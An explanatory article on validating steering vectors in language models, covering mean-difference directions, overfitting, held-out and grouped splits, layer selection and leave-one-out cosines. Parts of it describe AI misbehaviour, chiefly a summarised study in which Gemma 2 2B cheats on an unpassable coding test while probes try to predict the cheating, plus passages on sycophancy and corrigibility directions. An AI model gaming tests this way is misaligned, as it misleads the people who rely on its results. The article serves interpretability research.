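# Validating steering vectors: held-out prompts, signed margins and agreement across pairs

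## What a steering vector is and what validation has to show

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations. Researchers use it to detect a behaviour, such as flattery or a preference for quick rewards, and to push the model toward or away from that behaviour as it generates text. The method doesn't change the model's weights, and a few hundred pairs of example prompts are usually enough to find the direction, if the two prompts in each pair differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible.

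A steering vector can be computed from any set of pairs, even pairs with nothing in common, because every set has an average difference. Validation therefore has to show that the direction holds for pairs and prompts outside the set that produced it.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta used in much of the steering research, has 4,096 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer takes the vector at a token's position, combines it with information from earlier tokens, and adds the result to that vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the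 final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then uses the logits to calculate the probabilities of the next token.

An activation is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token position. The same word has a different activation at layer 5 than at layer 25. An activation carries no information about later tokens, so only the activation at the last token of a question carries information about the whole question.

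### From one pair to a direction

Braun (2025), in the Tübingen master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, makes two inputs, called a contrastive pair, from one item in a dataset on short-sighted preferences. The item offers a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. Both inputs contain the full question and both choices. Choosing (B) shows the target behaviour, myopia, so the positive input ends in "Answer: (B" and the negative one in "Answer: (A".

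Each input goes through the model separately. Braun records the activation at layer 13, at the position of the answer letter, where the choice is already in the text and the likeliest next token is a closing bracket. Write a_i⁺ for the activation of the positive member of pair i and a_i⁻ for that of the negative member. The pair difference is

δ_i = a_i⁺ − a_i⁻

The two inputs are identical up to the last letter, so most of what the question contributes drops out of the difference between them. The remaining difference has at least two ingredients, which a single pair can't separate: the text ends in "B" rather than "A", and it ends in the impatient answer rather than the patient one. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), the source of the method Braun uses, found that activations in this format always separate by letter, but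 begin to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the layers.

Averaging over many pairs can, if the pairs suit the purpose. The mean difference is

v = (δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_n) / n

and Braun computes it from 250 pairs per behaviour. If the myopic answer is "A" in half of the pairs and "B" in the other half, the constant effect of the letter cancels and the shared effect of the behaviour stays. If the myopic answer is always "B", the letter stays in v too, and no number of further pairs of that kind will remove it.

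With two numbers per activation in place of 4,096, the whole computation fits in a small table (the values are invented):

| Pair | a⁺ | a⁻ | δ | Cosine of δ with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.60 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.71 |
| 3 | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.99 |

The three differences add up to (6, 3), so v = (2, 1). Subtracting the average of the negative activations from the average of the positive ones gives the same result, so, as Braun notes, v does not depend on which positive is paired with which negative. The pairing does affect the individual δ_i and any measure of how well they agree.

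In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) give a formal reason to prefer the mean. They prove that adding the mean difference to the negative activations leaves a smaller average squared distance to their positive partners than adding any other fixed vector. The differences for individual pairs may still be far from the mean, and because the theorem is about distances between activations, it does not establish how the vector affects behaviour.

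### Reading with the vector and steering with it

To read with v, one projects an activation on it:

p(a) = (a · v) / |v|

Here a · v is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and |v| is the length of v. In the first row of the table, the positive activation projects to 3.13 and the negative one to 1.79. The direction orders this pair correctly because the positive projection is higher.

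Cosine similarity divides by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two vectors runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. A projection on v grows with the size of the activation, but a cosine depends only on direction, so it is the natural measure of whether two pair differences agree. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3, which would mean little in two dimensions, can be far larger than chance would produce in a model.

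To steer with v, one adds it to the residual stream at the chosen layer while the model runs:

a → a + λv

The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ steers the model away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues use the name contrastive activation addition for the whole procedure of computing the mean difference and adding it, and they add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. Braun tests the vector by giving the model the question and only the opening bracket of the answer, then comparing the logits of "A" and "B" with and without the vector. The vector is therefore computed at a position where the text already includes the answer letter, but applied before the letter appears.

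Panickssery and colleagues tested the myopia vector on 50 held-out questions with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The average probability of the myopic answer was 0.49 without steering, 0.66 at λ = 1 and 0.44 at λ = −1. Their sycophancy vector did worse on the same kind of test. The probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering. It fell to 0.56 at λ = −1, as intended, but also fell slightly, to 0.60, at λ = 1.

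Adding λv raises the projection p at that layer by exactly λ|v| on every prompt, whatever v is, so only the model's output can count as evidence that steering worked.

### Origins, and other ways to get a direction

The method in its present form dates from 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used just one pair. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to a model's activations, which turned hostile completions into affectionate ones. Two months later, in *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treated reading and control as two halves of a research programme and applied both to honesty, power-seeking and other traits. In December, Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs, reasoning that a larger and more varied set leaves less noise in the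 vector. Later papers often cite their work as Rimsky et al.

The mean difference has competitors:

- The first principal component of the pair differences is the direction along which they vary most, and Zou and colleagues use it as their "reading vector".
- A logistic-regression probe is a classifier that learns to tell positive activations from negative ones, and its weights form a direction.
- Gradient optimisation starts from an arbitrary vector and adjusts it step by step until adding it makes the model produce the desired text.

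These methods overfit to different degrees and can give quite different results on the same pairs. In Im and Li's comparison on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification), the average probability of the target answer under steering was 86% with the mean difference, 79% with a classifier's direction and 64% with the principal component. The principal component may have done worst because the direction in which pairs vary most can be nearly perpendicular to the direction in which positives differ from negatives.

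### Three claims that need separate evidence

Someone who reports that a steering vector "works" may be making any of three claims.

- **The direction is stable.** Another set of pairs, drawn in the same way, would give a vector v′ with cos(v, v′) close to 1.
- **It reads.** In new pairs, the positive member projects higher on v than the negative member does.
- **It steers.** On new prompts, adding λv changes the model's behaviour in the intended way.

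A steering vector can be stable across samples without ordering new pairs correctly, because an average can be stable even when the individual pairs disagree. Suppose six pairs in ten have a difference of +2 along some axis, the other four have a difference of −1, and everything else averages out. The mean is +0.8, so any large sample will give nearly the same vector, and that vector will order four in ten new pairs incorrectly. A vector may also be stable because it represents something other than the intended concept. If the myopic answer is always "B" in the pairs used to compute the vector, the vector will come out the same each time but may fail when the myopic answer is "A".

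In practice too, a stable vector can steer unreliably. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) drew repeated samples of 200 to 500 training activations. The resulting vectors had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.99, which is close to perfect by the first criterion, stability. Yet across 36 behaviours, steering moved about a third of the test prompts away from the intended answer, with the share for individual behaviours ranging from 3% to 50%.

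Reading does not imply steering, because a model may represent a behaviour without using that representation to produce it. In the myopia pair, the impatient answer is already in the text when Braun records the activation. Any model that keeps track of the text will carry some trace of that answer, and a direction can pick up the trace whether or not the model uses anything similar when it has to choose an answer itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes more generally that the direction may follow something that merely correlates with the target, or that later layers may never use the information.

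*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) puts this in the terms of causal inference. It distinguishes an association, where an activation predicts refusal, from the effect of an intervention, where changing the activation changes refusal. The activation could predict refusal without affecting it if an earlier layer encodes some other concept that influences both. Predicting refusal more accurately from the activation would not reveal this.

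Experiments have found directions that predict a behaviour but have little or no effect on it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports on directions that predict whether a model will give in. Removing a direction with a detection score of 0.632, well above what shuffled labels produced, did not change behaviour, and neither did removing one at 0.710. Removing a third, at 0.778, cut the flip rate by 4.8 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that three models are too few to fix a threshold, and removing a direction is a different intervention from adding one. But *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) tested both interventions at all layers, using empathy directions that were easy to detect, and found partial control at most. Zou and colleagues warned in 2023 that a direction that is good for reading a concept may not control it.

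Successful steering does not settle the other two claims. Braun and colleagues also computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) offers an explanation. There are many directions in which a small push barely changes the model's output, so adding any of them to a working vector has no visible effect. The paper's experiments on two small models are less convincing than this argument. It compares mean differences with principal components and reports cosines between −0.54 and +0.32, with little difference between the steered outputs. The outputs could be similar because the vectors are equivalent, or because neither vector does much. The argument holds without these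 experiments, and it means that a steering test can show that adding v has the intended effect, but cannot rule out that many other vectors have it too.

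## Overfitting to the fitting pairs, and how to split the data

The pairs used to compute a steering vector nearly always appear to confirm it. The positive member of a pair projects higher on the vector almost every time, even if researchers chose which member to call positive by coin toss. Activations have thousands of dimensions and a typical study has tens or hundreds of pairs, so the vector can overfit, meaning it fits those pairs and no others. Testing on pairs that weren't used to compute the vector exposes overfitting, provided those pairs really are new.

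### How noise passes for a direction

Overfitting is easiest to see in trained probes. Fifty pairs give 100 activations, each with D = 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B Chat. A linear probe computes w · a + b for each activation a and classifies it as positive if the result is above zero. It classifies all 100 correctly if the weights w and constant b make the result +1 on every activation labelled positive and −1 on every other. These conditions are 100 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless some activations are exact linear combinations of others, the equations have a solution for any labels, so perfect accuracy on the fitting pairs carries no information.

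Such a probe can be detected by testing it on held-out data. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, trained probes on 1,000 activations with random labels. On held-out activations, their accuracy averaged between 0.47 and 0.49 and did not exceed 0.53 at any layer of any model. When the labels marked whether the model had been given the image, the same kind of probe reached 0.99 on the same activations.

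The mean difference involves no search for a separating direction, so it might seem safe. It overfits too, because every pair difference is part of the average. Take the signed margin of pair i, which is the positive member's projection on v minus the negative member's:

m_i = (δ_i · v) / |v|

Writing out v as the average of n pair differences gives

δ_i · v = ( |δ_i|² + Σ_{j≠i} δ_i · δ_j ) / n

The term |δ_i|² is the pair's dot product with itself, which is always positive and grows with the number of dimensions. The sum contains the pair's dot products with all the other pairs, and if the pairs have nothing in common, those are negative as often as positive.

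For pure noise, a short derivation shows how far the self-product dominates. It does not come from any of the papers cited, and it rests on three assumptions:

- The pair differences are independent of one another.
- Each difference consists of D independent normal variables with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ, so the noise is isotropic (equally spread in every direction).
- D is large enough for |δ_i|² to stay close to its average, σ²D.

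Under these assumptions, the sum over the other n − 1 pairs has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about σ²√((n − 1)D). The margin is negative only if that sum falls below −σ²D, which lies √(D/(n − 1)) standard deviations under the mean. Therefore

P(m_i > 0) ≈ Φ(√(D/(n − 1)))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 50 pairs and 4,096 dimensions this is Φ(9.1), which is 100% for any practical purpose. With 100 dimensions it is Φ(1.43), or about 92%. A new pair is independent of v, so its margin is positive exactly half the time.

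The average of m_i over the fitting pairs is even less informative, because it equals |v| exactly and so can never be negative. In the noise example, |v| is about σ√(D/n), or 9σ, while the margins of new pairs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of σ. A histogram of the fitting margins would show a wide, clean gap between positives and negatives even though the data are only noise.

Real pair differences are not isotropic. They vary much more along some axes than along others, and D in the formula then has to give way to an effective number of dimensions,

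D_eff = (Σ s_k²)² / Σ s_k⁴

where s_k² is the variance of the pair differences along the k-th principal axis. If all the variances are equal, D_eff is D; if one axis dominates, it is close to 1. With 50 pairs and an effective dimension of 10, the formula gives roughly 67%. The inflation is smaller in that case but harder to recognise, because 67% looks like an honest, modest result.

Fitting accuracy is just as uninformative when the pairs share a real direction. Suppose every pair difference contains the same vector μ, of length 2σ, in addition to the noise. The exact direction of μ would order Φ(2), or 98%, of new pairs correctly. The estimated direction v also contains leftover noise of length σ√(D/n), so it orders only Φ(4/√(4 + D/n)) of them correctly. The table gives the share of pairs with a signed margin above zero.

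| Fitting pairs (n) | Noise only, D = 100: fitting pairs | Noise only, D = 4,096: fitting pairs | Noise plus μ, D = 4,096: new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 100% | 58% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 67% |
| 250 | 74% | over 99.9% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 98% | 92% |

Adding pairs reduces the inflation slowly but improves the direction much faster. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering improved as the number of contrastive examples grew, even though the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank. The same arithmetic may explain this result. In the noise model, |v| is about √(|μ|² + σ²D/n), which falls towards |μ| as n grows. A vector computed from a few pairs is long partly because of noise, so its length does not indicate quality.

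### What each fitting method can overfit to

Once the layer and token position are fixed, the mean difference has no settings to tune. Its errors come from the sampling noise just described and from any irrelevant feature that the positive members share, such as a constant answer letter. Other methods have more to tune, and what can be tuned varies by method.

The variation that the principal component follows may come from the behaviour, but it may also come from topic or length, and a few unusual pairs can dominate it when n is small. Im and Li point out that if every pair difference were identical, which is the ideal case for steering, there would be no variance and therefore no principal component. The component's sign is also arbitrary, since a component and its negative describe the same axis. A researcher has to use the labels to decide which end means "more of the behaviour". *The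 Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) requires both the axis and its sign to be chosen on training data. With 20 test pairs and a direction that performs at chance, picking the better sign on the test set raises the expected accuracy from 50% to 59%.

Discriminant and logistic probes are optimised to separate positive from negative activations, and the direction that separates them best may not be the direction in which they differ. Suppose that activations have two coordinates, that positives exceed negatives by 1 on the first and are equal on the second, on average, and that both coordinates have noise with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. The mean difference is (1, 0). A linear discriminant multiplies this by the inverse of the noise covariance, which gives the direction (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of the noise in the first, so the classes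 are 1.67 standard deviations apart along this direction rather than 1. But the direction is 39 degrees away from the mean difference, and adding it to an activation would lower the second coordinate, even though positives and negatives have the same mean there.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this trade-off in image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into the images, so they knew the true direction for each concept. Classifier weights separated the images better, but the mean difference was closer to the true direction at every layer and in all three controlled datasets. The classifier directions also depended on the regularisation strength (how heavily training penalises large weights) and on the random seed, especially with little data. The algebra also applies to language models, but the effect sizes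 may not carry over, because these were convolutional image models.

The difference so far comes from purpose and would remain with unlimited data, but small samples make it worse. The covariance matrix of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which 50 pairs cannot determine. In some directions, the fitting activations will happen not to vary within each class, and an unregularised discriminant treats these directions as perfectly reliable. Im and Li show that when a logistic probe is trained step by step from zero weights, the first step points close to the mean difference. Later steps can move well away from it, particularly with few samples.

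Cho, Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies whether activations reveal that an answer is correct. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Qwen2 7B, a rule based only on the two class averages stayed within half a percentage point of logistic regression with up to 100 labels, and was ahead by 1.2 to 1.5 points from 200 labels. On GPT-2, the probe's AUC peaked at 0.76 in three dimensions and fell to 0.62 in 32. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a three-dimensional probe did better than full logistic regression with 200 labels or fewer, but worse with 500 or more. The two papers disagree about what happens with plentiful data, but steering studies with tens of pairs are well below the label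 counts where they differ, and there the simpler estimate is at least as good.

Vectors optimised by gradient descent can overfit in more ways, because the optimisation fits the model's output. A vector can come to favour the exact wording of the target texts or exploit a flaw in the reward. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), an objective that raises the probability of a target text needs only prompts and responses that show the concept, whereas preference-based objectives also need a contrasting response to each prompt. A split has to keep each prompt and all its responses on the same side.

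*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example of overfitting to a reward. Kirin tried to make a 2.6-billion-parameter model answer more questions correctly by adding a direction to its activations. One candidate direction came from an adapter, a small module trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes outputs more likely in proportion to the reward they earned. The reward rose during training, but on 12 held-out tasks with four samples each, the model succeeded on 23 of 48 samples with the adapter, 22 with a random direction of the same size and 21 with no steering. A second adapter, trained to raise the score of the correct answer within a fixed text, did so in that format but had no effect when the model wrote freely.

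The experiment had too few tasks to rule out a modest benefit, and Kirin acknowledges that the pushes may have been too weak. Still, it shows that a rising training reward is weak evidence of a benefit. But vectors optimised on a single prompt have sometimes changed behaviour as intended on many others, so the fitting method alone isn't enough to tell whether a vector will work on new prompts.

### Fitting, selection and test sets

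Researchers need a second held-out set of pairs because they choose the layer, the token position and the multiplier λ as well as the direction. With 32 layers, three candidate positions and six multipliers, there are 576 combinations. (If the vector is used only for reading, there are 96, because scaling v by a positive number doesn't change which member of a pair projects higher.) If researchers try all of these on one held-out set and report the best result, that set is no longer an independent test, because they used it to select the result.

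The usual remedy is to divide the pairs into three sets. The researcher uses the fitting set to compute the direction at every candidate layer and position, and the selection set, which machine-learning papers call the validation set, to choose among the candidates. The researcher then measures the chosen combination once on the test set. If the result is disappointing and the researcher tries another layer, the test set has become a second selection set, and an unbiased result requires new pairs. Im and Li chose steering strength this way, trying six multipliers from 0.5 to 3 on a validation set, separately for each method, and reporting the outcome on a test set.

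Anything else computed from the data should be computed from the fitting set alone. Subtracting an average activation, rescaling the coordinates or reducing the number of dimensions leaks information about the test pairs if the computation includes them. Cho and colleagues therefore repeat these steps on the training part of every split.

With a fixed number of pairs, a larger fitting set leaves fewer pairs for testing. In the table above, increasing the fitting set from 50 to 250 pairs raised the accuracy on new pairs from 67% to 81%, which favours a large fitting set. But a small test set makes the accuracy estimate less precise. If the true accuracy is near one half, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 test pairs and 5 with 100.

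### Keeping near-copies on the same side

The split has to be made between independent units, and single activations or even single pairs are often not independent. If 500 myopia pairs consist of 100 questions in five paraphrases each, a random split into 300, 100 and 100 pairs leaves about 98% of the test pairs with at least one paraphrase of the same question in the fitting set. The test then partly measures how well the vector fits those particular questions. Splitting the questions 60, 20 and 20 and keeping all paraphrases of a question in the same set avoids this, but the 100 test pairs then count as only 20 independent items.

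The closest copies are +δ and −δ, which are the same pair with its sign reversed. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an earlier version of the same work in which one dataset contained both copies of each pair, and a random split divided many of them between the training and test sets. The probe had no constant term, so whenever it scored +δ correctly, it also scored −δ correctly. Its reported accuracy of 84.5% was measured largely on its own training pairs.

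A second probe classified single replies and scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the partner was in the training data. The probe had learned features specific to each pair, so it gave a test reply its partner's label, which was always the opposite. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports the same effect, with accuracy at one layer of 0.244 when the split separated pair members and 0.56 when it kept them together. A score well below chance is therefore a reason to check for leakage, even though leakage is usually described as inflating results. Because leakage can affect accuracy differently at each layer, a leaky split is also no use for choosing the layer.

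Near-duplicates can leak across a random split even when no question is repeated. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) uses several different questions about each scientist. A small neural-network probe on a Llama model had an AUC of 0.904 with a random split, but only 0.765 when all questions about one person stayed on the same side. Another method in the paper barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.908, so the inflation depends on how readily a method memorises. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a near-perfect AUC in a control with nothing to detect. It traced this to short or templated responses whose activations were nearly identical when averaged over tokens, and which the random split had put on both sides. Keeping these near-duplicates on the same side removed the leak.

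Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this kind of memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task gives every word a random label, the same one wherever it occurs. Because words recur across sentences, a probe can do well on new sentences, but only by memorising each word's label. They call a probe selective if it scores high on the real task and low on the control. Linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy, which is one reason to keep the method simple.

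Grouping does not always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect corrupted reasoning and found that keeping all variants of a problem together moved the AUC by at most 0.003 in five models. But only running the grouped version could show that, and it takes no extra compute.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each unit by a hash, a function that always turns the same identifier into the same number. Questions whose hashed identifier ends in 0 to 5 go to fitting, those ending in 6 or 7 go to selection, and those ending in 8 or 9 go to testing. New questions can then be added without moving the old ones, whereas a random shuffle reassigns everything without warning when the dataset grows. A separate count should confirm that no unit appears in more than one set.

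If every question is written in every template, grouping the pairs by question leaves templates shared between the sets, and vice versa. A strict split gives the test set new questions in a new template. With 100 questions in five templates each, one could fit on 60 questions in three templates (180 pairs), select on 20 others in a fourth and test on the last 20 in the fifth. The other 280 pairs go unused because each would share a question or a template with another set. Few researchers can spare that many pairs, so most instead group by whichever factor they expect to matter more.

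Splitting the data does not remove a confound that runs through the whole dataset. For example, if the answer letter is constant throughout the dataset, a direction for the letter will also pass on the test set. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* treats confounds and leakage as separate problems that need separate passes. In one of its datasets, balancing the topics removed the topic confound but not the leakage. *Excess Separability* (2026) supplements the usual random-label control with a comparison to the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts, without any activations. A direction that does no better than that classifier may be picking up those surface differences.

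### Choosing the layer

Suppose a vector is worthless at every layer, so that each test pair has an even chance of a positive margin. With 20 pairs, the probability that a given layer orders 15 or more correctly is

P(X ≥ 15) = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

A researcher who had fixed the layer in advance could reasonably take 15 out of 20 as evidence. But if the researcher looks at 32 layers and the layers are independent, the probability that at least one of them reaches 15 is

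1 − (1 − 0.021)³² ≈ 0.49

A single layer has a 1-in-48 chance of getting at least 15 of 20 pairs correct by luck, but the chance that at least one of 32 independent layers does so is about 1 in 2. The chance that the best layer gets at least 14 correct is 0.85. Using more pairs is the best protection. With 100 pairs, the chance that any of the 32 layers reaches 75% by luck is about 1 in 110,000.

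Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the same residual stream, and neighbouring layers tend to get the same pairs right and wrong. The probability would be 0.021 if all 32 layers made identical errors, 0.15 if they behaved like eight independent layers, and 0.49 if they were all independent. The true value lies between these extremes and has to be estimated from the data. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), on models of proteins, accounts for the correlation between layers by shuffling the labels the same way at every layer, which preserves it. It also sets a separate threshold for each layer, because a trained probe fits noise more easily at some depths than at others.

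The measured inflation varies considerably. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best layers of each language model differed by less than 0.015 in score, so the choice among them hardly mattered. Test scores differed from the scores used for selection by 4.3% on average across 12 models and by 14.1% at most, and part of the largest gap was sampling noise. The inflation was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In nine of 36 comparisons, the middle layer that had seemed better than the model's output turned out worse. EEG models differ from language models, but EEG work and steering both tend to use small, noisy datasets, and the language-model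 figures come from much larger samples than 20 pairs.

A comparison with chance also has to include the search for the best candidate. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) simulated data with no real effect and picked the best of eight candidate models. Its significance test gave false positives 24% of the time when it didn't account for this selection, and 4% of the time when it repeated the whole selection on every reshuffled dataset. The equivalent for steering vectors is to swap the labels within pairs at random and rerun the full scan of layers each time, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* does for its 29 layers.

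One can also reuse a layer from earlier work on the same model, which needs no search or selection set, though that layer may not be the best for a new behaviour. If one does search for a layer, cross-validated accuracy seems to be a better guide than summary statistics of how far apart the classes are. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, cross-validated accuracy was the only selection rule that consistently matched or beat the best single layer. A standardised difference between the class means picked layers scattered through the network.

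### Nested cross-validation when pairs are few

With 60 pairs, a three-way split might leave 36 for fitting and 12 for each of the other sets, which is too few for any of the three purposes. Cross-validation makes better use of the pairs. It divides them into equal parts called folds, fits on all but one, scores the one left out, and repeats until every fold has been scored. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses five-fold cross-validation on its training data alone to choose a detection layer from 32, keeping both members of each pair in the same fold.

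Ordinary cross-validation can choose a layer or estimate performance. If the same folds do both, the estimate is too high for the reason given above. Nested cross-validation separates the tasks with a loop inside a loop. For 60 pairs from 60 different questions:

1. Divide the pairs into five outer folds of 12 and set one aside.
2. Divide the other 48 into three inner folds of 16. At each layer, fit the direction on 32 pairs and score the remaining 16, three times over.
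3. Pick the layer with the best average score, and refit the direction there on all 48 pairs.
4. Score the 12 pairs set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat for the other four outer folds.

Every pair serves once as a test pair for a direction it did not influence. With 32 layers this takes 485 fits, but each fit is only an average of stored activations, so the language model doesn't have to run again. If several pairs share a question, both loops must split the data by question.

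The result describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than one vector. The five rounds may even choose five different layers, which is worth reporting because it means the data do not clearly favour any layer. The vector for actual use comes from running steps 2 and 3 once more on all 60 pairs. It uses slightly more data than the tested vectors did, so the estimate should be a little pessimistic, if anything.

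Researchers who have compared the nested estimate with the simpler one have found small differences. Cho and colleagues put the bias at +0.005 for Qwen2 7B and −0.026 for GPT-2 Large, and *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* puts it at 0.010 or less. But Cho and colleagues had 817 questions. With 20 or 60 pairs, the scores at each layer are much noisier and the highest is more likely to be due to chance, so these figures don't justify skipping the nesting.

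### Holding out a whole condition

Even a properly grouped split draws its test pairs from the same sources as its fitting pairs. An unreviewed study that one independent researcher posted on a forum illustrates how much this overlap can hide. The researcher gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, a coding test it could not pass and an easy way to cheat. The 17 conditions combined different ways of cheating with different kinds of emotional steering. The researcher then used probes to predict, from the activation at the end of the prompt, whether the model would go on to cheat.

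Under five-fold cross-validation, the probes' AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90. When the researcher held out one whole condition at a time for testing, it fell to between 0.49 and 0.52 at every layer. The probes had probably learned to detect the condition. Cheating rates differed widely between conditions, from 4% under one kind of steering to 44% under another in the same scenario. With equal numbers of responses from those two conditions, a probe that only distinguished between them would have an AUC of 0.77 for cheating.

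The study covers a single small model, and the two AI judges that labelled the responses agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. The collapse could also have occurred because the model represents the decision differently in each condition, in which case a direction would be real but would apply only within its own condition. Under either explanation, the figure of 0.85 did not show how well the probe would do in a new situation.

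*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a milder drop on a much larger scale, with classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Logistic regression on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on a conventional test set, but 0.912 on a dataset excluded entirely from training. Across four models, the gap was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points. The classifiers were still far better than chance, but their error rate was no longer negligible.

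Some directions still work on a condition that was left out of the fitting. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained its probes on four types of reasoning error and tested them on a fifth, holding out each of the five types in turn, and the probes still flagged the type they had not seen. This leave-one-condition-out test requires a label for each pair's source or condition but no new data, so it can be run alongside the ordinary split whenever the pairs come from more than one source or condition.

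## Leave-one-out cosine: measuring whether the pairs point the same way

A held-out test shows whether a direction carries over to new pairs, but not how closely the pair differences point the same way. This directional agreement determines how many pairs a stable vector needs. When agreement is high, a few dozen pairs give nearly the same mean as a few thousand would, but when it is low, the mean changes noticeably from one sample of pairs to the next.

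Cosine similarity measures agreement across pairs, but the cosine between each pair difference and v comes out too high because v already contains that difference.

### Full-mean, leave-one-out and pairwise cosines

For a set of n pairs, three measures are in use or easy to compute:

- The full-mean cosine, cos(δ_i, v), compares one pair difference with the mean of all n.
- The leave-one-out cosine, cos(δ_i, v_{−i}), compares it with v_{−i}, the mean of the other n − 1.
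- The average pairwise cosine, ρ, is the mean of cos(δ_i, δ_j) over all n(n − 1)/2 combinations of two different pairs.

Braun plots each pair's cosine with the mean of all pairs, as well as the cosines between pairs. The practice of leaving out the pair being tested comes from work on word representations. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, looked for a direction that represents the relation between a part and its whole, such as wheel and car. They computed the direction without the word pair being tested, following Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, and used random word pairs as a baseline. They recovered the relation only partially and concluded that the models' word embeddings do not seem to encode a general part-whole relation.

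The three invented pairs from the first section, whose differences add up to (6, 3), show how far the measures can diverge:

| Pair | δ | Full-mean cosine | Sum of the other two | Leave-one-out cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.60 | (4, 4) | 0.32 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 0.71 | (5, 0) | 0.32 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 0.99 | (3, 2) | 0.96 |

Pairs 1 and 2 point slightly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.14. This doesn't show in their full-mean cosines, which are 0.60 and 0.71. Their leave-one-out cosines are about half as large. The other two pairwise cosines are 0.71 and 0.60, so ρ is 0.39.

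### Why the full-mean cosine is too high

Four differences of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), have no direction in common. Their mean is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which has length ½. Its dot product with each difference is ¼, so each full-mean cosine is ¼ ÷ ½ = 0.5. The mean of the other three differences is perpendicular to the one left out, so each leave-one-out cosine is 0.

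If n differences are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between each one and the full mean is 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs, 0.14 for 50 and 0.06 for 250. Pure noise in a language model gives close to the same values, since random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine is positive because the full mean includes δ_i itself, which adds the self-product |δ_i|² to the calculation. The same term inflates the signed margins of the pairs used to fit the vector.

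Now let the pairs agree to some extent. Suppose every difference has length 1 and every two of them have the same cosine ρ. The dot product of δ_i with the sum of all n differences is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and the squared length of that sum is n(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Dividing the dot product by the length gives

full-mean cosine = √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Without δ_i, the dot product is only (n − 1)ρ, and the squared length of the remaining sum is (n − 1)(1 + (n − 2)ρ). Therefore

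leave-one-out cosine = ρ / √((1 + (n − 2)ρ) / (n − 1))

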